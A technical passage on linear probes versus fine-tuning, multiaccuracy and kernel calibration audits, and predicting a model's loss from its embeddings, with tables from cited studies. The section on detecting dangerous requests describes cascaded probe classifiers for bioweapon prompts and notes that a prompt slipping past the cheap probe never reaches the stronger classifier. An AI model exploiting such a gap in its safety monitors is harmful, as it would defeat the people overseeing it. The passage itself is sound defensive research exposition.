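Convexity means the loss halfway between two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The fine-tuning loss in the film-review example is not convex. The settings w₃ = θ = 1 and w₃ = θ = −1 both fit the labels perfectly, but the setting halfway between them, w₃ = θ = 0, does no better than a constant prediction. The result of fine-tuning can therefore depend on where training starts and which path it takes.

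A probe with a fixed ridge penalty has exactly one best weight vector w. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove this for a probe that scores responses and learns from pairs of a better and a worse one. They also tried 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and one other setting. With the embeddings already stored, all 540 runs took about nine minutes on one GPU. Every run correctly ordered at least 99.5% of pairs similar to the training data, and picking the best run changed accuracy on an outside benchmark by only 0.03 percentage points.

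By one estimate, training a probe takes about a thousandth of the compute needed for full fine-tuning. This excludes running the frozen network once on every text, which both methods require. Once trained, many probes can also share one pass through the network, whereas each fully fine-tuned copy needs its own.

The amount of data a probe needs depends on how many of its weights are nonzero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study scores that are linear in fixed features and learned from n comparisons. With d weights, the best method's worst-case squared error shrinks like d/n. If only k of the weights are nonzero, it shrinks like (k/n)·log(d/k). For d = 4,096 and k = 50, the second expression is about 19 times smaller, though the two rates may have different constant factors.

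Malladi and colleagues point out that people fine-tune networks with more than 100 million weights on a few dozen examples without severe overfitting, even though counting weights in the same way would suggest that fine-tuning needs far more data. Fine-tuning starts from a good solution and usually stays near it, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much data it needs.

### Distorted features

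Fine-tuning can, however, damage the features a network learned in pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on image classifiers and ten kinds of distribution shift. Fine-tuning was more accurate on new images like the training images, averaging 85% against 83% for linear probes, but less accurate on shifted images, averaging 59% against 66%.

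An example with two inputs illustrates their explanation. Suppose x₁ measures praise in English and x₂ measures praise in French, and the network's single feature is h = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. The correct score is 2(x₁ + x₂), and all the training reviews are in English, so x₂ = 0 during training. A probe that predicts the score as wh learns w = 2, which is also correct for French.

Fine-tuning that starts from w = 0 changes w and θ₁ together, but θ₂ gets no gradient because x₂ is always zero in the training data. With small steps, training keeps w² − θ₁² constant and stops when wθ₁ = 2, which gives w ≈ 1.25 and θ₁ ≈ 1.60. English reviews now get the correct score of 2x₁, but French ones get 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. Fine-tuning has changed the feature only for the kind of input in the training data, so no single w now suits both languages. Starting at w = 0 did not prevent this, because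 it keeps θ fixed only in the first step.

Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example, w is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the residuals are zero and the weights don't change. On their ten shifts, this was on average 1 percentage point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on shifted ones. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Kumar and colleagues prove their main result only for networks with two linear layers, and only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Fine-tuning beat probes even on shifted data when the pretrained network was weaker or the new images closely resembled the training images.

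Tomihari and Sato give a second reason why probing first helps. To first order, the change in the embedding is proportional to w, while the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of w. The large w from a fitted probe can therefore correct the output with a smaller change in the embedding. When they rescaled w before fine-tuning RoBERTa, larger values almost always led to smaller changes in the features. They expected a large w to make the model overconfident. On one dataset, however, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 21.7 percentage points with probing first and 21.2 without it. Dividing the outputs by a suitable constant reduced both gaps to about 5 points.

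### Reward models

The best-documented comparison on language models concerns reward models, which are trained to give higher scores to the chatbot responses people prefer. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, either freezing the network or fine-tuning it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. HHH Alignment and MT Bench contain different kinds of prompts and responses from the training data.

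| Training pairs | Network | Same distribution | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 training pairs, fine-tuning scored 3.9 points higher than the linear probe on familiar data and 3.7 points lower on HHH Alignment, as the theory of distorted features predicts. But the two methods scored the same on MT Bench, so the evidence for distortion comes from only one test set. With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning scored higher on every test set.

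The column for familiar data also shows the difference between approximation error and estimation error. Fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, and all of that gain came before 40,000 pairs, so the model's remaining error was mostly approximation error. The fine-tuned model kept improving with more data.

The fine-tuning here used LoRA with r = 32 rather than updating all the weights directly, and Yang and colleagues describe the part they trained on top of the frozen network as nonlinear. A strictly linear probe might have levelled off lower.

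They also tried to prevent distortion during fine-tuning by training the network to keep generating the preferred responses from the same embeddings. With 8,000 pairs, this version scored 69.0, 71.9 and 69.8 on the three tests, better than either alternative. With 400,000 pairs, it scored 73.2, 79.8 and 73.4. Fine-tuning this way can therefore learn new features while avoiding some of the damage that plain fine-tuning can do.

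A frozen model can also score badly because its training data lead to the wrong w, as happened with the deception probes. Li and colleagues trained reward models for responses to images on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text. They used 15,000 pairs each time. One set of pairs was a curated public collection. In the other, the preferred response was a real caption, and the worse one was the same caption with an error added, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. The table again shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly.

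| Training pairs | Part trained | Multimodal RewardBench | Five of its categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | linear probe | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| Curated | language network and probe | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Edited captions | linear probe | 68.2 | 58.4 |

On the whole benchmark, changing the training pairs helped the probe about as much as unfreezing the network did. Part of that gain is an artefact, because one category largely rewards a preference for a certain length. The last column excludes that category and questions about image content. On the remaining questions, the better pairs narrowed the 6.9-point gap between the probe and the fine-tuned network by 4.0 points.

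A linear function could therefore do better than the 54.4% from the curated pairs. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the edited captions contained more than twice as much text.

### Who did what to whom

The gap can be much wider for a task that depends on the relations between words. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia and then tested them on marking the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?" One linear function of the token vectors picked the start of the answer, and another picked its end. The F1 score measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

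| Parameters, without token vectors | Untrained network | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned minus frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 8.2 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 13.7 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 20.2 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 21.1 |

Larger models gave better frozen embeddings but benefited even more from fine-tuning. The frozen condition was also easier than a true probe, because Griffiths and Musolesi still trained the table of token vectors at the bottom of the network. In the kernel, they kept both the bracketed term and K₀.

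A stricter test trained only the two linear functions and the vector of the marker between question and sentence. The largest model's score fell to 31.6, compared with 28.0 for an untrained network. By that measure, fine-tuning added about 34 points, and most of the frozen condition's apparent gain from the pretrained layers came from adapting the token vectors.

All four models are tiny by current standards, and the largest was still improving when its pretraining stopped. The widening gap may not continue in models a thousand times larger. Part of the gap may also come from the format, since nothing in the models' pretraining resembled a question followed by a marker and a sentence.

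### Detecting dangerous requests

Running costs can matter more than the last few points of accuracy to a company that has to check every prompt sent to a chatbot. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares three kinds of detector for requests for help with biological weapons: linear probes on the chatbot's own activations, a copy of the chatbot's last layer retrained as a classifier, and separate fine-tuned classifiers of various sizes. The researchers trained each detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

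Performance is the share of harmful prompts the detector caught while wrongly flagging between 0.1% and 10% of harmless ones. Computation figures are percentages of what the chatbot itself needs. Those marked with an asterisk are illustrative, because the real ones would reveal confidential details of the model.

| Detector | Extra cost (%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over tokens | 0.1* | below the smallest separate classifier (cost 0.6) |
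| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1* | between separate classifiers costing 2 and 9 |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | about the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25* | slightly above a separate classifier costing 25 |

The two probes that need the least computation are trained in the same way and differ only in pooling. One averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. The better one scores every token, smooths the scores with a moving average and takes the highest value. This pooling is not linear, but it needs no further training and almost no computation.

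Retraining one layer clearly outperformed the probes, but retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results further. For this task, a little nonlinear processing near the output seems to be enough to get most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The retrained layer also did better on the test prompts than expected from its loss on data like the training set. Cunningham and colleagues think it generalises well because it builds on a larger model's features.

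A detector that uses little compute can also decide which prompts go to one that uses more. If a probe uses 0.1% of the chatbot's compute and passes on 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the chatbot, the two together add about 5.1% to the compute for harmless prompts, instead of 100%. In the tests, using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first detector cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. But the study didn't include attempts to fool these particular detectors, and a harmful prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

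### Choosing between them

A learning curve can help with the choice. It is made by fitting the probe on a quarter, half and all of the labelled texts and scoring each fit on held-out texts. If the score is still rising, more labels or a better-chosen penalty may be enough. If it has levelled off too low, as the frozen reward model's did, the remaining options are a different embedding, a nonlinear readout or fine-tuning. The curve can't show whether the labelled texts are the right kind, which was part of the problem with the curated image pairs.

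Probes are the better choice when the embedding already contains the property in linear form and labels are scarce, or when many detectors have to share one model. They are also safer when the texts they will be used on differ a lot from the labelled ones, provided the frozen features are good. Fine-tuning is better when the task needs a combination of features that the network has not computed and there are enough labels to learn it. With the reward models, fine-tuning was ahead on every test only after somewhere between 8,000 and 40,000 pairs, but that range applies to one model and one kind of data. Fitting a probe first is reasonable even for someone who plans to fine-tune, since it takes little compute.

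Fine-tuning changes the embedding, so it can't replace a probe for finding out what a particular embedding contains. An audit's result also depends on whether it uses the embedding from before or after fine-tuning. If a model is fine-tuned on squared error without a penalty until the gradients vanish, its residuals on the training texts will be uncorrelated with its new embedding but may still be correlated with the old one.

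## What does an audit restricted to linear functions test?

A linear audit needs only the outputs of the predictor f, the true outcomes and an embedding h(x) of each text. The method comes from fairness research, where the aim was to find groups of people for whom a model's predictions are systematically too high or too low.

### An audit of d + 1 averages

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, start from a class C of functions whose values lie between −1 and 1. A predictor f is multiaccurate for C with tolerance α if

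E[c(x)·(y − f(x))] ≤ α for every c in C

where E is the average over the population. (They write f(x) − y, which makes no difference if C contains −c whenever it contains c.) If c is 1 for texts about tax and 0 for all others, the average is the mean residual on tax texts times their share of the population. A mean residual of 0.1 on a fifth of all texts therefore gives 0.02.

For a linear audit, C consists of the functions w·h(x). The weights need a limit, because doubling them would double the average and make α meaningless. The usual choice is to rescale the embeddings so that none is longer than 1, and to allow every w of length at most 1. Since w is the same for every text, it can come out of the average:

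E[(y − f(x)) w·h(x)] = w·m, where m = E[(y − f(x)) h(x)]

Among weight vectors w of length 1, the one pointing in the direction of m maximizes w·m, and the maximum is the length of m, ‖m‖. For example, if m = (0.03, −0.04), the best weights are (0.6, −0.8), which give w·m = 0.05. So f is multiaccurate for these functions exactly when ‖m‖ ≤ α.

The audit covers infinitely many weighted sums, but it tests only whether d averages are zero. These averages are the entries of m, one for each coordinate of the embedding. If the probe includes a constant, the audit also tests whether the mean residual E[y − f(x)] is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, that makes 4,097 averages. When the mean residual is zero, the entries of m are the covariances between the residual and the coordinates.

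The length of m depends on the scale of the embedding. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, so does its entry in m. Applying any invertible matrix A to the embedding changes m to Am, which can be longer or shorter but is zero only if m is zero. Such a change can therefore affect whether ‖m‖ is below 0.05, but not whether some linear function of the embedding predicts the error, because the class of linear functions stays the same.

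### Minutes and hours

In the minutes-and-hours example from Dey and colleagues, every answer has a confidence of 0.8, and one fifth of the answers are wrong, all of them to conversion questions. The calibration error is zero, but the residual is −0.8 for those questions and +0.2 for the rest.

Write μ_conv for the average embedding of the conversion questions and μ_other for that of the rest. Then

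m = 0.2·(−0.8)·μ_conv + 0.8·0.2·μ_other = 0.16·(μ_other − μ_conv)

The audit amounts to comparing the average embedding of examples labeled "right" with the average embedding of those labeled "wrong". If the averages are 0.5 apart, ‖m‖ is 0.08. The auditor doesn't have to know that conversion questions exist, because the labels are enough to separate the two groups.

Recalibration can't remove this error. If the system had originally reported 0.9, lowering its confidence to 0.8 would have reduced the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, the minimum for any single value. But if one coordinate of the embedding were 1 for conversion questions and 0 for all others, adding 0.2 to the confidence and subtracting that coordinate would give 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. This linear correction would remove the remaining 0.16, which can't be detected from the score alone.

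### Ridge regression and fresh data

In practice nobody knows m, and an auditor has to estimate it from n labelled cases. Ridge regression on the residuals r does this. With the averages subtracted from H and r as before, the solution is

w = (HᵀH/n + λI)⁻¹ m̂, where m̂ = Hᵀr/n

The vector m̂ is the sample version of m. When the penalty λ is very large, w points in almost the same direction as m̂. When λ is smaller, the matrix in front of m̂ gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary little.

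The sample used to fit the function can't also be used to test it. On that sample, the function's average product with the residuals is w·m̂, which is positive unless m̂ is zero, and m̂ is almost never zero, even if m is. For example, suppose all embeddings have length 1, the squared residual averages 0.16, and m = 0. The plain average of rᵢh(xᵢ) over 100 cases still has a typical length of √(0.16/100) = 0.04.

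An auditor can remedy this by freezing the fitted function g(x) = w·h(x) + b and applying it to new labelled cases. If f is multiaccurate with tolerance zero, the product of g(x) and the residual averages zero on new data, apart from sampling error. An average more than about two standard errors above zero is evidence of a real fault in f.

Dey and colleagues simulated such audits. Each question had a confidence of 0.35 or 0.65 and belonged to one of two equally common groups. In one group the true chance of a correct answer was higher than the confidence by some amount, and in the other it was lower by the same amount, so the confidence was calibrated. A ridge regression learned from 500 questions, using four indicators for the combinations of confidence and group, and then faced a separate set of questions. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 simulated audits that reported a fault:

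| Test questions | No error | Error of 5 points | Error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| 500 | 5 | 47 | 99 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 89 | 100 |

The detection rate of a test that used only the confidence stayed near 5% throughout, the false-alarm rate the researchers had chosen. With 2,000 questions and an error of 5 points, a test that used the four indicators directly, with no fitting stage, detected the fault 98% of the time. The ridge auditor probably did worse because its weights were fitted on only 500 questions. Real audits can need far more data, because an embedding has thousands of coordinates instead of four and the auditor isn't given the ones that matter.

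The best features to use also depend on the fault. When the confidence itself was distorted and the groups didn't matter, the confidence-only test did better with 500 questions than the test using the four indicators (68% against 56%).

### The kernel form of the test

The squared length of m can be written without any weights. Take a second case (x′, y′), drawn independently of the first, and let r and r′ be the two residuals. Then

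‖m‖² = E[r h(x)]·E[r′ h(x′)] = E[r r′ h(x)·h(x′)]

This average compares pairs of cases, and it is positive if cases with similar embeddings tend to have residuals of the same sign. In the minutes-and-hours example, let the embedding be a single coordinate that is 1 for conversion questions and 0 otherwise. The probability that both cases are conversion questions is 0.04, and the product of their residuals is then 0.64. The average is therefore 0.04 × 0.64 = 0.0256, which is the square of 0.16.

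A kernel test replaces h(x)·h(x′) with another measure of similarity, k(x, x′). The expectation E[r r′ k(x, x′)] is called the squared kernel calibration error. The linear audit is the special case k(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′), and adding 1 to this kernel also tests the mean residual. Every valid kernel is a dot product of some longer list of features, so a kernel test is a linear audit on a different embedding. For some kernels, including the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2s²) under mild conditions, that list is infinite and a value of zero means that the residual averages zero given everything in h(x). Dey and colleagues stress that with a finite list, zero means only that the residual times each feature averages zero.

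The auditor estimates the quantity by averaging rᵢrⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different cases. Leaving out the products of a case with itself removes the upward bias in ‖m̂‖², which arises because those products can't be negative. The test has no weights to fit, so it can use every labelled case, provided the auditor chose the embedding and the kernel beforehand and none of the cases was used to fit f.

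To set the threshold, Dey and colleagues subtract the average from the vectors rᵢh(xᵢ), multiply each one by a random number from a normal distribution, and recompute the statistic many times. They count a detection when the original statistic exceeds 95% of the recomputed values. When a model gives several answers to one question, they first average the vectors within each question and compare only different questions. Otherwise, mistakes shared by answers to the same question could make a calibrated score fail the audit.

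‖m‖ can be small even when the errors are large. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of text, one always positive and the other always negative, and f predicts 0.5 for both. Every prediction is off by 0.5. If the two kinds have embeddings of length 1 with a dot product of ρ, then ‖m‖² = (1 − ρ)/8. At ρ = 0.98, ‖m‖ is only 0.05, although a linear function separates the two kinds perfectly.

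Dey and colleagues also audited the confidence scores of real language models after recalibrating them. In one set of 30 tests, audits based on the models' internal features reported remaining faults in all 30, while audits based on the score alone did so in 7. A stricter version of the tests, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, found none. They located the faults with decision trees, which are not linear. One tree picked out 510 answers by a Qwen model. The average confidence of these answers was 0.92, but only about 1% were correct. Nearly all of them had been cut off at the 1,024-token limit before reaching a final result. Once the researchers knew this, they could find almost the same set by flagging answers of exactly 1,024 tokens.

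### Correcting a face classifier

Kim and colleagues used linear audits to repair classifiers as well as to test them. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs the outputs of an existing classifier f₀ and a fairly small set of labelled cases, but no access to the classifier's weights. It first splits the inputs into those that f₀ scores above 0.5 and the rest, since false positives and false negatives may have different causes. It then repeats four steps:

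1. Fit an auditing function g to the errors f(x) − y on each half and on the whole set.
2. Choose the set on which g has the largest average product with the errors.
3. Stop if that average is at most α.
4. Otherwise multiply f(x) by e^(−ηg(x)) on the chosen set and rescale, which lowers predictions that the audit found too high and raises those it found too low.

Each round lowers the average loss by on the order of α², and the loss can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most on the order of the initial loss divided by α². In theory, each round needs fresh labelled data, for the same reason that a single audit needs held-out data. When labels are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one batch and adding noise to limit overfitting.

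They also prove that multiaccuracy can imply accuracy. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. Let ŷ be +1 for negative cases and −1 for positive ones within S, and 0 outside S. If some function c in the class differs from ŷ by at most τ on average, then the classifier's error rate on S is at most

2(α + τ)/γ

The proof uses the product ŷ·(f(x) − y), which equals |f(x) − y| within S and is therefore at least one half there whenever f puts the case on the wrong side of 0.5. The product's average over the population is then at least γ/2 times the error rate on S. Replacing ŷ with c changes that average by at most τ, and multiaccuracy limits the new average to α. The error rate on S is therefore at most 2(α + τ)/γ, which is 10% when γ = 0.2 and α = τ = 0.005.

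The condition on c is hard to meet because the class must already contain a function that nearly predicts the labels within S and is close to zero everywhere else. A function that only identifies S would miss a predictor that outputs 0.5 for everyone in a balanced group, since the mean residual there is zero even though the predictor does no better than chance. Few linear functions of an embedding are likely to meet the condition for a small group.

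For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. It reached 98.4% accuracy on similar pictures. They audited it on two other collections: LFW+a, which has a similar demographic mix, and PPB, which is balanced by sex and skin colour. The auditor was a ridge regression on the output of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them. They fitted the auditor, without race labels, to predict the derivative of the classifier's loss, which has the same sign as f(x) − y but puts more weight on confident mistakes.

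The algorithm stopped after 7 rounds on LFW+a and 5 on PPB. The table gives error rates in per cent, along with those from retraining the last two layers of the original network on the same audit data. The categories are Black and non-Black in LFW+a, and dark-skinned and light-skinned in PPB.

| Group | LFW+a: before | After | Retrained | PPB: before | After | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
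| Everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Black or dark-skinned | 10.2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Non-Black or light-skinned | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Black or dark-skinned women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Black or dark-skinned men | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
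| Non-Black or light-skinned women | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-Black or light-skinned men | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Errors on women fell by half or more in both collections, and errors on dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5% with only 855 labelled pictures. However, the overall error rate of 4.1% for LFW+a is inconsistent with the error rates for women and men. Women made up 21% of the pictures, so those rates imply about 4.9%, a much smaller improvement on 5.4%.

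Men's error rates rose more than fourfold in both collections, although on PPB the rise was from about one mistake to four. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" theorem for any group the auditor can identify, but it only limits the new error rate to three times the old one plus a term that depends on α and the group's size. Retraining did better overall in both collections, but it requires access to the network. With smaller audit sets, the gap narrowed and the audit-based correction could do better than retraining.

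The auditing function can also show where the errors are. On PPB, the pictures with the largest values of g in the first round were all of women, and those with the smallest were of men in suits. After one correction, the pictures with the largest values in the second round were all of dark-skinned women.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the audit with the classifier's own last two layers in place of the autoencoder:

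| Embedding for the audit | LFW+a: women | Men | Black women | PPB: everyone | Women | Men | Dark-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 11.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| Last layer | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Second-to-last layer | 12.6 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 17.0 |

They conclude that the autoencoder works best, and suggest that it preserves information such as skin colour, which a network trained only to recognise gender may discard. The evidence for this is weak. PPB's test set has 415 people, so the overall error rates correspond to about 16, 18 and 21 mistakes. On LFW+a, the autoencoder helped women more but left men with more errors. Its overall advantage there depends on the doubtful 4.1%, compared with 4.9% and 4.5% for the two layers.

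In theory, an audit can still benefit from using an embedding other than the classifier's last layer. If the classifier was trained to convergence without a regularization penalty, its residuals on the training data are uncorrelated with that layer, so an audit that uses it can find only faults that appear on other data.

### From multiaccuracy to multicalibration

Multiaccuracy averages the residual over all levels of the prediction, so errors at different levels can cancel. Suppose that f gives half of all tax texts a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, while the true rates are 0.4 and 0.6. The residuals are +0.1 and −0.1, so an audit using a function that identifies tax texts gives an average of zero. Multicalibration rules out such errors because it requires the mean residual for tax texts to be near zero at each level. For linear functions, this means checking d + 1 averages per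 level, or 40,970 in total for Llama 3.1 8B with ten levels. The minutes-and-hours example has only one level, so the two properties coincide there.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this by letting each test function depend on the prediction f(x) as well as on the input or an embedding. It defines the multicalibration error as the largest average product of such a function with the residual, and proves that finding a large multicalibration error is about as hard as predicting the losses of f better than f itself does.

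A predictor implies an estimate of its own loss. If f(x) is the true probability of a positive outcome, the expected squared error is f(x)(1 − f(x)). For an outcome y of 0 or 1, the actual squared error differs from this by

(y − f)² − f(1 − f) = (1 − 2f)(y − f)

The unexpected part of the loss is therefore the residual times a known factor, 1 − 2f. If a function predicts this part, then multiplying that function by 1 − 2f gives a function that is correlated with the residual.

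The theorem quantifies this in both directions. Let L(x) be a prediction of the loss, and let its advantage a be the amount by which its mean squared error is lower than that of the estimate f(1 − f). Then the function (L − f(1 − f))(1 − 2f) has an average product of at least a/2 with the residual y − f. Conversely, if a function δ with values between −1 and 1 has an average product of β > 0 with (1 − 2f)(y − f), then adding βδ to f(1 − f) and clipping the result to the range 0 to 1 gives a prediction with an advantage of at least β².

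With a confidence of 0.8, the self-estimate of the loss is 0.16 for every answer. The actual loss is 0.04 for correct answers and 0.64 for the conversion questions, so the self-estimate has a mean squared error of 0.0576. A loss predictor that recognises conversion questions has no error, so its advantage over the self-estimate is 0.0576. The theorem guarantees that the average product with the residual is at least 0.0288, and here it is 0.0576.

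An auditor can therefore regress the loss on an embedding with ordinary software and check whether the regression predicts the loss on new data better than f(1 − f) does. If the correction to f(1 − f) is a linear function of h(x), this tests the averages E[(1 − 2f)(y − f) h(x)], which differ from those in m when f varies. The test also can't detect errors at f = 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

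The result also applies to networks with a second output that predicts their own loss. If that output predicts the loss better than the self-estimate does after training, the main predictions can't be optimal, because the same internal vector contains information that would improve them. An embedding from a different model can give the auditor information that the original predictor never had.

Gollakota and colleagues trained six types of classifier and four types of loss predictor on two tables of bank customers. The loss predictors tended to have a larger advantage when the classifier had a higher calibration error in its worst group. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated. None of the loss predictors was an ordinary linear regression, and the experiments did not use a language model.

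### Errors that a language model's confidence doesn't show

A language model's next-token probabilities also give an estimate of its loss. If they are correct, the expected value of the loss, −log p(next token), is their entropy. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tested whether linear probes on middle layers predict the actual loss better than the output does. Carmichael first regressed the loss on the probability of the most likely token and the norm of the activation vector, then trained the probes to identify tokens whose loss was higher than the regression predicted.

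In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. Controlling for the top probability and the vector's length reduced it to 0.289, and adding entropy as a control reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. Most of the information such a probe captures is therefore already available in the output, but not all of it. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained even after controlling for the predictions of a small nonlinear network trained on the last layer.

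The practical benefit was small. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, then flagged the 10% of tokens with the highest probe scores and the 10% with the lowest confidence. In GPT-2, the probe caught errors that the confidence flags missed, amounting to 10.8% of all errors. Random flagging would have caught 8.1%. When each method flagged 20% of tokens, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. In seven of nine question-answering tests, also with 20% flagged, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught 10.9–13.4% of errors that confidence missed, but those tests had no random baseline. On fluent false statements, the probe's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

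The signal also varied greatly between models. With the first two controls, the correlation was 0.313 for Mistral 7B and 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same depth and width as Mistral 7B. In one 1.4-billion-parameter model, the correlation fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, although the model had become much better at predicting text. Nonlinear probes didn't recover the missing signal in the models where Carmichael tried them.

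In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. Some of the planted answers gave hours in place of minutes, and others were off by one or ten times too large. A logistic probe at the best layer distinguished altered conversations from correct ones with an AUC between 0.985 and 0.997, depending on the model. The best uncertainty measure based on output probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The four models that ran without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in words.

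The probes did more than memorise examples. Testing them on new problems changed the AUC by at most 0.003, and the AUC stayed above 0.91 for a type of error absent from training. Probes trained without examples of unit confusion detected it perfectly.

Yet the same probes did no better than chance (AUCs from 0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether a planted error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. This is weaker evidence against linear audits than it seems, because Goel and colleagues fitted the probes to the presence of a planted error, whereas an audit fits them to errors in the final answer. Another linear function of the same vectors might have predicted those errors. Planted errors also probably turned few correct answers wrong, since the four models solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points.

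An experiment by Dey and colleagues is closer to an audit. It covered four models and two sets of questions with fixed answer options. They used ridge regression on the vectors of the middle and last layers, together with the probabilities of the options, to predict whether the chosen answer was correct. In two of the eight comparisons, this clearly beat the best predictor that used only the probabilities, lowering the squared error by 0.008 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. The other six comparisons showed no clear difference, and neither did two more with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

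*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a similar result for six models that write code by repeatedly refining a whole draft. Linear probes could read information about correctness in all six, but had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence.

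## Which errors does a linear audit miss?

A predictor can pass a linear audit and still be wrong about every text. Its errors may depend on the embedding in a way that no weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates can capture, or its training may already have removed the part of the errors that a weighted sum could detect. The audit can also miss errors that affect too few texts.

### The part of the error that a linear function can reach

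Let e(x) = E[y | x] − f(x) be the expected residual for a text x, the true probability minus the prediction. Real outcomes also vary by chance around the true probability, but this noise averages zero for every text and so adds nothing to any population average. Now fit e(x) by least squares on the embedding:

e(x) = ℓ(x) + q(x), with ℓ(x) = v·h(x) + c

The remainder q(x) averages zero and is uncorrelated with every coordinate of h(x), because otherwise a small change in v or c would improve the fit. So for any probe w·h(x) + b,

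E[(y − f(x))(w·h(x) + b)] = E[ℓ(x)(w·h(x) + b)]

The result of a linear audit does not depend on the remainder q. Two predictors with the same ℓ therefore get the same result from every linear audit on this embedding, even if q is zero for one and large for the other.

The squared error of f also splits in this way, into the noise, E[ℓ(x)²] and E[q(x)²]. Adding ℓ(x) to the prediction removes E[ℓ(x)²], but no linear function of h(x) can reduce E[q(x)²]. An auditor can estimate ℓ from labelled texts, but needs a richer class of functions to estimate the size of q. Some of q may depend on information that the embedding does not retain.

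### Four groups, all wrong

Suppose a company uses a predictor to estimate how likely each incoming message is to be a complaint. Each message's embedding has two coordinates. The first, a, is +1 for English and −1 for French, and the second, b, is +1 for messages about bills and −1 for messages about deliveries. The four kinds of message are equally common, and the predictor gives every message a probability of 0.5.

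| Message | a | b | Prediction | True rate | Residual e | e·a | e·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, bill | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| French, delivery | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
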